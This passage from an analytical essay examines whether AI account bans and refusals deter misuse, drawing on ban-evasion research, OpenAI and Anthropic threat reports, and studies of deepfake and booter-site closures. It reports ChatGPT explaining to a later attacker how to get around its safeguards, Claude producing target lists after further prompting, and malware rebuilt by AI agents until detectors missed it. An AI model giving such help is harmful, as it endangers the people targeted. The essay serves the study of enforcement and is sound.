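Mother Jones (2026), a US magazine, reports that alarmed OpenAI staff debated whether to notify the police before company leaders decided against it. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes 30 complaints in which people who were at the school allege that investigators recommended a referral and that officials responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations had played any part.

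OpenAI already had a system for finding people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activity. O'Leary acknowledged that the system missed the attacker's second account, which OpenAI found only after the attacker's name became public and then gave to the police. The letter doesn't say when that account was created, but Bond reports that, according to OpenAI, the attacker created it after the company closed the first one. If so, the attacker evaded the ban, which had removed access only temporarily.

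It isn't clear how hard it was for the attacker to return. According to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, the victims' families allege that OpenAI's support messages told people with closed accounts how to open new ones, so there was nothing to evade. The wording they quote refers to "deletion", which may mean that OpenAI wrote it for people who had closed their own accounts. OpenAI's *Creating a new ChatGPT account after deletion* now distinguishes those people from users whose accounts the company deactivated, but the current page doesn't show what OpenAI sent a banned user in 2025. Harrison Dupré also infers from O'Leary's letter that the second account used the attacker's real name. That would explain how OpenAI found the account so soon after the name was published, though O'Leary didn't confirm the inference.

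A new account also starts with a clean record, so reviewers who depend on a pattern of messages lose it unless they can connect the two accounts. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises a later Mother Jones article, based on undisclosed sources, about conversations on the second account. ChatGPT reportedly explained how the attacker could get around its safeguards and then gave advice relevant to an attack. OpenAI did not respond to The Canadian Press about the article. If the article is accurate, the ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT or lead OpenAI to examine the new account more closely.

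O'Leary promised four changes:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria for police referrals, which it had already loosened.
- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would direct distressed users to support in their own area.
- The company would improve its detection of people who return after a ban, giving priority to the most dangerous, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use for violence.

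Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026 but gave no comparable earlier figure (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. These would be more useful if they included how many banned users OpenAI catches returning and how long they had been back.

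Several facts are still not public. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and the attacker's use of its products. In late October, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that the company had asked a court to review the order.

The Tumbler Ridge case proves that a person whom OpenAI banned for violent content could return unnoticed and later kill people. A single case can't show how often banned users return, or how many people wrote similar messages, lost their accounts and never hurt anyone. It also doesn't establish that referring the account to police would have prevented the attack, because that depends on what police would have found and could lawfully have done eight months earlier. The attacker's return isn't good evidence of unusual determination to use ChatGPT, because it may have taken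 very little effort.

A Florida case suggests what passing information to law enforcement can achieve. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May 2026, and officers went to check that the woman was safe. She had saved screenshots of his threats to her, and the police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

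Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan. But closing his account could not have warned the woman, and he was already getting new phone numbers from apps to keep contacting her. When a user threatens a particular person, passing on information about the threat may matter far more than cutting off the user's access.

### Who comes back after a ban?

No AI company has published what share of the people it bans return. The closest evidence comes from older online communities, especially Wikipedia, which keeps unusually complete public records of its bans.

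Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, started with groups of accounts, each of which Wikipedia's moderators had traced to a single person or organisation. Within each group, they looked for pairs in which one account was created after the other was banned. They kept only the first pair from each group, so that a few persistent people could not dominate the results, which left 8,551 pairs.

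The median gap between the ban and the new account was 4 days and 20 hours, but gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days. The original accounts lasted a median of 18 days before the ban, and the replacements lasted 3.5 days. About 32% of the replacements outlasted the originals, and the people behind these tended to swear less than before. This resembles restrictive deterrence, since they carried on but took more care.

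Putting these medians into the earlier formula gives a rough illustration. Someone whose accounts always lasted 18 days, and who took 4.8 days to return, would be active 79% of the time. If each account lasted only 3.5 days, that would fall to 42%. So even when people return after a ban, catching them sooner the next time can remove much of their activity.

People who evaded bans had also edited more, and over a longer period, before they were banned. Their original accounts made a median of 15 edits over 18 days, compared with 3 edits over four hours for banned accounts with no known successor. This fits the distinction between determined actors and casual misusers, because those who returned had usually put more effort into the site. But the difference may partly reflect how moderators find evaders. If someone makes three rude edits, loses the account and makes three more from a new one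 the next month, moderators have very little evidence to link the two accounts.

Niverthi and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict ban evasion from an account's record at the time of its ban. Given one future evader and one other banned user, the model would rank the evader higher about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company could use such a score to decide which banned users to watch for. A model for chatbots would need different data, because this model's most useful data came from Wikipedia edit histories.

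The study can't show how often banned users return, because it includes only evaders whom moderators caught and whose new account was also banned. It leaves out people who came back and behaved well, and people who came back and were never noticed. Undetected evasion may be common. Niverthi and colleagues cite official figures from Reddit, the discussion site, showing that moderators identified only 10% of ban evaders. Reddit can calculate that share only for evaders it has found by other means, so the true share may be lower.

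Temporary bans give a better idea of how many people stop. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block, for offences such as personal attacks and repeatedly undoing other people's edits. Within six months 30% had left the community, a third of them during the block. Of all the editors blocked, 52.3% were blocked again at some point, and the other 47.7% had no further recorded offence.

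Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil give two figures for the share of people who offended again within six months, 18% in their introduction and 38.5% in their analysis. The higher one fits their other results better, because half of the repeat offenders were blocked again within 32 days, and they alone make up about 26% of everyone in the study, which is already above the 18% figure.

Longer blocks drove more people away but did not reduce repeat offending, which is consistent with evidence from ordinary crime that the severity of punishment matters less than its certainty. Editors who thought their block was unfair were more likely to offend again, and those who apologised were less likely to. Repeat offending was much rarer when a moderator shortened the block after an appeal. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil suggest that this made the system seem fairer, but moderators may have been lenient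 with people who were likely to behave anyway.

The study excluded accounts that seemed to exist only to cause trouble, and every editor in it had been active for at least a month. These editors therefore resemble an AI company's regular customers who break a rule, rather than determined actors such as a scam network. Some editors with no further offence may also have returned under another name.

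Research on Reddit and other social networks has also examined much larger removals, including the closure of whole communities. In Niverthi and colleagues' summary, these measures led a large fraction of users to leave the platform, while a few evaded the ban and carried on. People whom Twitter banned for toxic behaviour became more active on Gab, a rival network, but lost their audience.

AI bans don't cause that loss, which is one reason to expect them to have weaker effects. A propagandist's social media account may have taken years to attract its followers, and a replacement starts with none. A chatbot account has no audience, so a banned user can write the same scam message just as well from a new account, whether with the same company or a rival. OpenAI has found threat actors using different AI models at different stages of their work. A ban from one service may then delay them only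 until they move that stage to another.

### Are bans empty if accounts are cheap?

Many people don't return after a ban, even when they easily could. They may be embarrassed, worried about what the company knows, or not interested enough in the misuse to sign up with another email address. This is a reply to the reasonable objection that a ban achieves little when a new account is free. On that view, the user loses nothing of value, is without access for perhaps an hour, and learns what to avoid next time.

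The two arguments can describe the same enforcement. Among the 1,000 hypothetical misusers, almost four fifths of bans fall on people who will be back the next day, so an investigator who sees the bans one by one would probably think them futile. But the bans also reduce the number of active misusers from 1,000 to about 91 at any given time, which someone counting active misusers would call a great success.

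Neither count reflects how much harm each person does. If each determined actor does 50 times as much harm per day as a casual misuser, the total falls only 23%, from 5,900 units a day to about 4,550, even though bans have removed more than 90% of the people. Even that figure overstates the bans' effect, because many of the 900 casual misusers would have lost interest after one picture anyway.

Account bans largely fail to stop determined actors, at least while accounts are cheap and detection is slow. They probably do stop many casual misusers, though the evidence comes from Wikipedia and social networks, and nobody has tested this on an AI service. Bans would work better against determined actors if providers found linked accounts together, caught returning users sooner and made new accounts more expensive.

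An AI company could test the reply with its own records by counting how many of the people it bans for a first offence return within 90 days on an account it can link to them by payment card, phone number or device. This count would be a minimum, because it would miss the most careful evaders. To allow for people who would have stopped anyway, the company could randomly give some first-time, low-harm offenders a one-day suspension instead of a ban, then compare how much misuse each group commits afterwards across all linked accounts.

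## How do determined actors respond to detection and refusal?

Opening a new account is only one way to respond to enforcement. A determined actor can also stop, pause, do less, disguise the work, switch to another tool, or go back to working without AI. Several of these responses look the same to the AI company:

| Response | What the company sees |
|---|---|
| Stop | The requests end |
| Pause | The requests end, then resume |
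| Do less | Fewer prohibited requests |
| Disguise the work | Fewer requests that its systems flag |
| Change account | An apparently new customer |
| Change tool | The requests end |
| Work without AI | The requests end |

Most of the evidence about what groups really did therefore comes from those that later gave themselves away.

### A refused plan that went ahead

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The six-part plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without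 ChatGPT.

The refusal seems to have had little effect on the operators. The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and mentioned the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen running on local computers, so the operators had people and software that could write a plan. The progress report covered five of the six original parts. The refusal delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most, and setting up the fake accounts might have taken that long anyway.

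The campaign still failed to find an audience. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each. The user reported that social networks removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. Those removals probably hurt the campaign more than the refusal did, because the operators could write their own propaganda but needed social networks to reach Japanese voters.

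Other operators responded to a refusal by asking for something milder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist switched to stories based on anonymous sources. In another, the operator of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated softer wording and kept building the platform.

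A refusal may reduce harm in such cases even if the operator carries on, but it can also fail completely. Claude refused to produce a weekly report for a user connected to Chinese police, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

Professionals can also leave the harmful purpose out of the request. Claude refused when two Iranian security units asked openly for profiling and propaganda, but it helped with much of their surveillance software. OpenAI described a similar pattern in October 2025 among Russian-speaking malware developers. After ChatGPT refused their direct requests, they asked for pieces of code that each had innocent uses.

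### Evading a victim's defences

Hackers who use AI have to get past their victims' security software as well as the AI company's monitoring. Anthropic's case study of GTG-20006, its label for a Russian-speaking espionage group, mainly covers the security software. The group's activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

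Security companies normally make espionage harder by learning to recognise a group's malware, which forces the group to write new malware. GTG-20006 had automated this work. Its AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks by themselves) checked whether security products had detected its tools. If so, the agents altered and rebuilt the tools and checked again until no product detected them. The human operator mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instructions. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden of detection back onto defenders, because capable attackers could, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond.

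The group may still have been vulnerable to enforcement by Anthropic itself. It used Claude to rebuild the tools, so losing Claude would have made its victims' defences harder to evade again, at least until it connected another model. Anthropic says that it disrupted the operation but doesn't say how the group reacted, so outsiders can't tell how long replacing Claude took.

### Working on a victim's account

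GTG-20006 picked victims for their intelligence value. Anthropic's report contrasts this with several hackers who attacked whatever they could get into. Anthropic suspects they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of the hackers downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for access codes that developers had left inside.

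These hackers chose targets opportunistically, but their misuse was planned and persistent. They went from one compromised company to its customers, and in one case took data belonging to roughly 200 of them. During several break-ins they stole the victims' API keys, which are codes that let software use an AI model at the account holder's expense. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

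Stolen access defeats several measures that would otherwise make bans more effective. Raising the price of an account deters a fraudster who has to buy one, but not a thief who uses someone else's. An identity check identifies the victim, and if the AI company closes the account, the victim loses the service. Attacks made with a stolen key also look like the victim's own activity. The main risk for the thief is that the victim may notice an unexpected bill and cancel the key.

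Free computing power was reason enough for the affiliates to use stolen keys, and Anthropic doesn't say that bans drove them to it. But stolen keys would also protect anyone who expected a ban. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

### Returning under other names

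Other actors open many accounts of their own. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in support of the Awami League, a political party. A custom program requested 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 image descriptions every time. Automation makes extra accounts easy to use, but it also leaves a pattern that can connect them. Anthropic banned the accounts, expected the operator to try again, and built detection around the operator's habits.

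Companies with large budgets can spread their activity much more thinly across accounts. Anthropic accuses several Chinese AI developers of using fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that one of them, Moonshot AI, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which is within the range of an ordinary customer. Operators affiliated with another developer, Alibaba, used each account far more heavily. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that they reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account.

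"Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2024, returned with different methods. When OpenAI banned the operation's new accounts in 2025, it found that the operators were using ChatGPT mostly for text and making far fewer images with it. They also wrote instructions for video tools, apparently supplied by other companies. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, had found that the operation's use of AI images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published reports on it.

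This could be restrictive deterrence, since the images had made the operation conspicuous, or an ordinary change of format, since short videos were replacing pictures. The new version attracted few people. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.

Switching to another company's AI doesn't always help actors avoid detection, because AI companies share information. OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to a network OpenAI had banned the year before. OpenAI also told Anthropic about a network in Kenya that had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, and Anthropic then found someone using Claude to write fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50.

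Clear cases of groups that gave up are much harder to find, perhaps because few groups do, or because a company cannot confirm that a group has stopped.

### Operations that could manage without AI

How much a ban hurts a group depends on how much the group relies on the banned tool. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed two influence campaigns that relied only partly on ChatGPT. The Russian campaign ran a supposed think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center, led by an invented woman named Mia Clark. The Iranian campaign used seven fake journalists to pitch editors articles about the US-Iran war.

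Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian campaign 4 on a six-point scale of impact. Most campaigns OpenAI catches rate 1 or 2. During protests in Bolivia, the Russian campaign spread a fake recording of a water company employee warning that the government would cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government had to deny it. The Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

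People produced much of this material. The Social Research Center's local employees, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians, did most of its original research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that both campaigns resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. Banning the accounts removed that help, but the operators still had their staff, contacts with editors and money. They had already bypassed OpenAI's block on access from Russia to use ChatGPT.

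A ban can also come too late. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the finished system was unaffected because it runs on the service's own computers with a local AI model.

At the other extreme are the North Koreans who get remote jobs at technology companies under false identities and send their wages to the regime. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) found that they seemed unable to do basic technical work, or even write professional messages, without AI. A worker who was suddenly banned in the middle of a working week could lose their job. But any capable model would do in place of Claude, so how much a ban hurts them depends on how quickly they can find another.

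### Open models and resold access

Substitution, a form of displacement, means replacing a lost tool with another that does the same job. A banned user can switch to a rival service, an open-weight model, or resold access to the same model. Resold requests still reach the original developer, which can detect them and cut them off, but the developer has no account to close when the user runs a downloaded model.

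Attackers use both open models and resold access. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attacks' lower cost largely to attack software that anyone can obtain, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and the NCSC did not see AI giving typical attackers capabilities they would otherwise lack.

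The NCSC shows that attackers have alternatives to an ordinary account, but not that bans caused them to switch. Many may never have had an account with a large AI company. Someone who starts with an open model because it is cheap adds to the number of attacks without having switched from another service.

Open models also refuse much less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* notes that such models are much cheaper to run than the closed systems they match.

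Resold access is riskier for the buyer. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold discounted "Claude" access that secretly connected customers to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Someone who loses a legitimate account and buys stolen or unauthorised access instead risks this kind of fraud, and can hardly complain to the police about it.

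### What is a delay of six months worth?

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a group that has to rely on them loses some capability. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that they trail by six to seven months on cyber tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a similar gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, with leading open models performing about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

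For much planned misuse, this delay makes almost no difference. Most of the scammers whom OpenAI banned in 2025 wanted simple things such as translation, and a six-month-old model translates romantic messages well. The delay matters only for tasks that only the newest models can do.

Finding unknown flaws in software may be such a task. If a developer gives a powerful new model to defenders first, they have several months to fix what it finds before attackers have an open model as good. Suppose the new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders fix a constant share m of the remaining flaws every month. When attackers catch up after L months, 1,000 × (1 − m)^L flaws are left. With invented values for m:

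| Share fixed each month | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 885 | 820 |
| 15% | 522 | 348 |
| 40% | 130 | 36 |

Delaying attackers helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws. Slow defenders waste most of it, while fast ones can remove nearly all the flaws before attackers catch up.

A flaw that developers have fixed can still endanger users who have not yet received the update, and publishing the fix may show attackers where to look. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open model, GLM 5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

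Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open models have advanced so much that the debate over who should have Mythos no longer matters. That seems too strong while open models still lag behind closed ones. If defenders always have the newest models and attackers are always six months behind, defenders keep an advantage beyond the first six months, though it shrinks if the gap continues to narrow. But attackers who steal a key to a current closed model avoid this delay.

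### Can enforcement affect determined actors at all?

Most of the groups above found another way after being detected or refused. Enforcement can still affect determined actors if the alternative costs more, takes longer or increases their chance of getting caught, but the evidence for these effects is uneven.

The best evidence that enforcement makes misuse harder for determined actors is a case in which one failed. A Russian-speaking extortionist, called GTG-50020 in Anthropic's report, wanted a Claude model that the company had not yet released. The actor tried more than a dozen routes and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but never got it. The same person did steal keys to models already on sale. Anthropic's controls kept the newest model from a skilled and persistent criminal, but anyone who could steal a customer's keys could use the older models.

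Anthropic found only one case of misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and it involved distillation. Stronger safeguards may have pushed people towards weaker models. But Fable only went on general sale in June 2026, and some misuse may have escaped detection.

There is little good evidence that enforcement delays determined actors. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the network could build an audience. By then the network had published at least 8,913 articles with hardly any response, so it might have failed even if Anthropic had not intervened. No company has published how long a banned group takes to return to its previous level of activity, which would be the most useful figure here.

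Exposure probably does more damage than losing an account, at least to operations that depend on secrecy. The Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that these updates revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Editors can now look out for the fake journalists' names, and the think tank's employees can find out who was paying them. A group can replace a ChatGPT account in minutes, but it would need much longer to recruit new staff who believe their employer is respectable.

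Public exposure doesn't worry every malicious actor. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese hacking group as university students, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Publicity might not harm that student's job prospects much.

Arrest would be the most serious consequence, but Anthropic reports no arrests in the cases described here. State employees are unlikely to fear arrest by the government that pays them, but criminal groups have more reason to worry. According to OpenAI, workers at a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, asked ChatGPT about the penalties for running online scams. At least some of them were evidently thinking about prison, though they carried on working. Police do sometimes catch organised hackers. On 1 October 2026 The Record, the news site that published Antoniuk's article, reported the arrest of a teenager suspected of leading KillSec, a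 ransomware group. The arrest is evidence about AI enforcement only if an AI company's information helped the police, and the headline did not mention any such help.

### The cases that companies don't publish

All these case studies come from companies describing people they caught. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Such cases help show what determined actors can do, but they provide almost no basis for estimating how often it happens.

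The people in the published cases may also be unusually careless. The Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location, but then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of their own server. More careful groups may still be using the same services undetected, in which case the published cases overstate how well detection works.

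The published record also has an opposite bias, and probably exaggerates how often determined actors come back. A company can publish a second report on a group that returns after a ban, but a group that breaks up after its first ban appears only once, and nobody follows it up. People who read the refusal policy, decided the risk was too high and never opened an account don't appear at all, so the record can't show how many potential actors enforcement deterred.

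## Do site closures and new laws reduce misuse or move it?

When a whole website closes or a country passes a law, researchers can count misuse on the remaining sites instead of following one group at a time. These counts can show whether misuse fell overall, but showing that the same people moved from one site to another is much harder.

### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement can mean a change of target or offence, as well as of place, time, method or tool. If an image generator refuses to make a nude image from a photograph of a man's former partner, he may choose someone else whose photograph the filter accepts, or threaten to post real pictures of his former partner. Another offender may also take the first one's place, as when police arrest a seller and a rival takes over the customers.

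The opposite of displacement is diffusion of benefits, in which offending also drops in places that a measure doesn't cover. If a council puts cameras in one car park, thieves may also avoid the one next door because they don't know which areas the cameras cover. Online, the owner of one deepfake site might close it after hearing that police had seized another.

In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention and found displacement and diffusion about equally often. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, 102 of more than 200 evaluations allowed some check for either effect, with 574 checks in total. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the original gain.

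The 26% is the share of checks in which two reviewers saw results "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crime that moved. A project with many checks is counted many times. Displacement may be more common online than in these mostly physical settings, because people can easily search for another site.

The displacement rate, which is the rise elsewhere divided by the fall at the target, is a more useful measure of a closure. If closing a site removes 100 harmful posts a week and other sites gain 30, the rate is 30% and the net fall is 70 posts a week. A rate far above 100% means something besides displacement is contributing to the rise elsewhere.

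### The week MrDeepfakes closed

The deepfake forum MrDeepfakes started because of an earlier ban. In February 2018 Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum with more than 90,000 subscribers, and MrDeepfakes opened about a week later. Many r/deepfakes members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026).

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a federal crime to publish sexual deepfakes and required platforms to remove them on request. President Trump had already indicated that he would sign it, and did so on 19 May. MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. It is not known whether the provider was reacting to the bill.

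Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one event and looked for its effects on three other sites. They collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote.

One site was 4chan, an anonymous message board, where the researchers studied a section for requests to find or make sexual images. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a sexual deepfake, often of a girlfriend, classmate or colleague. They withheld the names of the other two sites to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section called "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes". Website B is an image-sharing site whose users label their own uploads, and the relevant labels were "AI-generated", "Fakes" and "Celebrities".

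### How to build a synthetic control

A simple comparison of posts before and after the vote would be misleading, because a site may be growing or shrinking anyway. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro needed an estimate of what each deepfake section would have done if neither event had happened. They built one, called a synthetic control, out of the other pornographic sections of the same site. The procedure has five steps:

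1. Count the weekly posts in the deepfake section and in every other section.
2. Using only the weeks before the vote, give each of the other sections a weight. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. A computer chooses the weights that make the weighted average follow the deepfake section as closely as possible.
3. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same weighted average for the weeks after the vote. This is the prediction.
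4. Subtract the prediction from the actual number of posts.
5. Repeat the exercise for every other section, pretending that it was the one affected. If many of them also stray far from their predictions, the gap in the deepfake section means little.

In an invented example with two comparison sections, X and Y, two thirds of X plus one third of Y exactly matches the deepfake section before the vote.

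| Week | Section X | Section Y | ⅔ X + ⅓ Y | Deepfake section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 140 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 150 | 110 | 110 |
| 3 | 100 | 160 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 (after the vote) | 110 | 170 | 130 | 160 |

The deepfake section has 160 posts in week 4, up from 120 in week 3. A simple comparison of the two weeks would put the effect at 40 posts, but the section had already been growing by 10 posts a week. The synthetic control predicts 130 posts for week 4, which puts the effect at 30.

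In the fifth step, the researchers measured how much worse the prediction for each section became by dividing its average squared error after the vote by that before it. On Website A, this ratio was 79 for posts in the deepfake section, the highest of the 27 sections tested. If the vote and closure had made no difference, each section would have been equally likely to have the highest ratio, so the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

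### More posts on all three sites

These are the average weekly differences between actual and predicted activity after the vote. "New contributors" are people who had not posted for two months.

| Site and section | Measure | Weekly difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
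| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven measures rose well above the prediction. The other two did not differ clearly from it, although "Celebrities" was lower. The extra posts over 23 weeks equalled about 23% of all posts made during the study in Website A's deepfake section, 15% in the 4chan section and 5% under Website B's "AI-generated" label.

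The 4chan result is weaker than the researchers' label of "significant" suggests. With only ten sections available, the test could not produce a p-value below 0.100, so the result could not meet the usual 5% standard. The site was also offline from 14 to 25 April, returning three days before the vote. Some of the later rise could have come from users posting requests they had saved up, though that would hardly explain a rise that lasted for months.

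### Did the misuse move?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly redistributed deepfake activity and did not suppress it. They have fairly good evidence against suppression on these three sites, but much weaker evidence that activity moved there from MrDeepfakes, because they did not trace anyone from one site to another, which would be impossible on 4chan.

The increase on Website A is also too large to fit a simple move from MrDeepfakes. In the researchers' comparison, MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained 737 a week, which would be a displacement rate of about 550%. Its deepfake section also gained about 2,560 more new contributors than predicted over the 23 weeks, while only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes.

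These figures are rough. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average when it closed, people who had only watched there may have begun posting elsewhere, and someone who returned to Website A after a two-month break would count as new. But former MrDeepfakes posters seem unlikely to account for most of the increase.

Better AI tools may explain much of it. The synthetic control assumes that the deepfake section would have kept pace with ordinary pornography, but ordinary pornography doesn't become easier to produce when a new image or video model comes out. The results for Website B fit this explanation. The "Fakes" label, used for pictures altered to look like someone else, is the closest match to what MrDeepfakes offered, and it hardly changed. "AI-generated" rose, but that label can also cover pictures of people who don't exist.

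Timing is also a problem on Website A, because activity began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users may have anticipated the Act, or reacted to the UK's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess the risk of illegal content by 16 March. They repeated the analysis with 16 March as the starting date and again found a large rise, of 763 posts a week. This confirms that the rise was real but doesn't identify its cause. The rise began seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, so the closure can't have started it.

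The law could also have affected the comparison sections, because it covers real intimate images published without consent as well as fakes. Website B's comparison sections included "Voyeur" and "Upskirt". If the Act deterred people from posting there, the prediction for the deepfake section would be too low, and that section would seem to have grown when it had held steady.

The study measured the combined effect of losing one site and of a new criminal offence that prosecutors had barely begun to use. It came too early to test the Act's removal requirement, because platforms had no duty to remove anything until May 2026, almost eight months after the data ended. The researchers saw no sign of removals on any of the sites, and Website A appeared to ignore requests.

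The study also doesn't describe casual misusers well, because it counted people who contribute to specialist forums. A teenager who uses an app to undress someone in one photograph and sends it to friends would not appear in the data. If teenagers like this stopped when they heard about the new law, the data would not show it. The 4chan section probably comes closest to casual use, since posting a request there takes no skill.

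### Closing sites that sell attacks

Better evidence on closures comes from the trade in denial-of-service attacks, the cheap rented attacks that police advertisements tried to discourage. Sensors around the internet record these attacks whichever site sold them, so researchers can see whether the total falls when some sites close.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) uses five years of such records to compare kinds of police action. Closing a single seller reduced attacks briefly, and wider disruption reduced them for longer. After HackForums, a forum where many sellers advertised, closed its market for attacks in 2016, the number of attacks worldwide stayed lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI combined site seizures with arrests, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

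A later, larger international operation had a shorter effect. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of seizures that began in December 2022. Global attack volume fell by 20–40% after the first wave but barely changed after the second. The overall effect lasted about six weeks at most.

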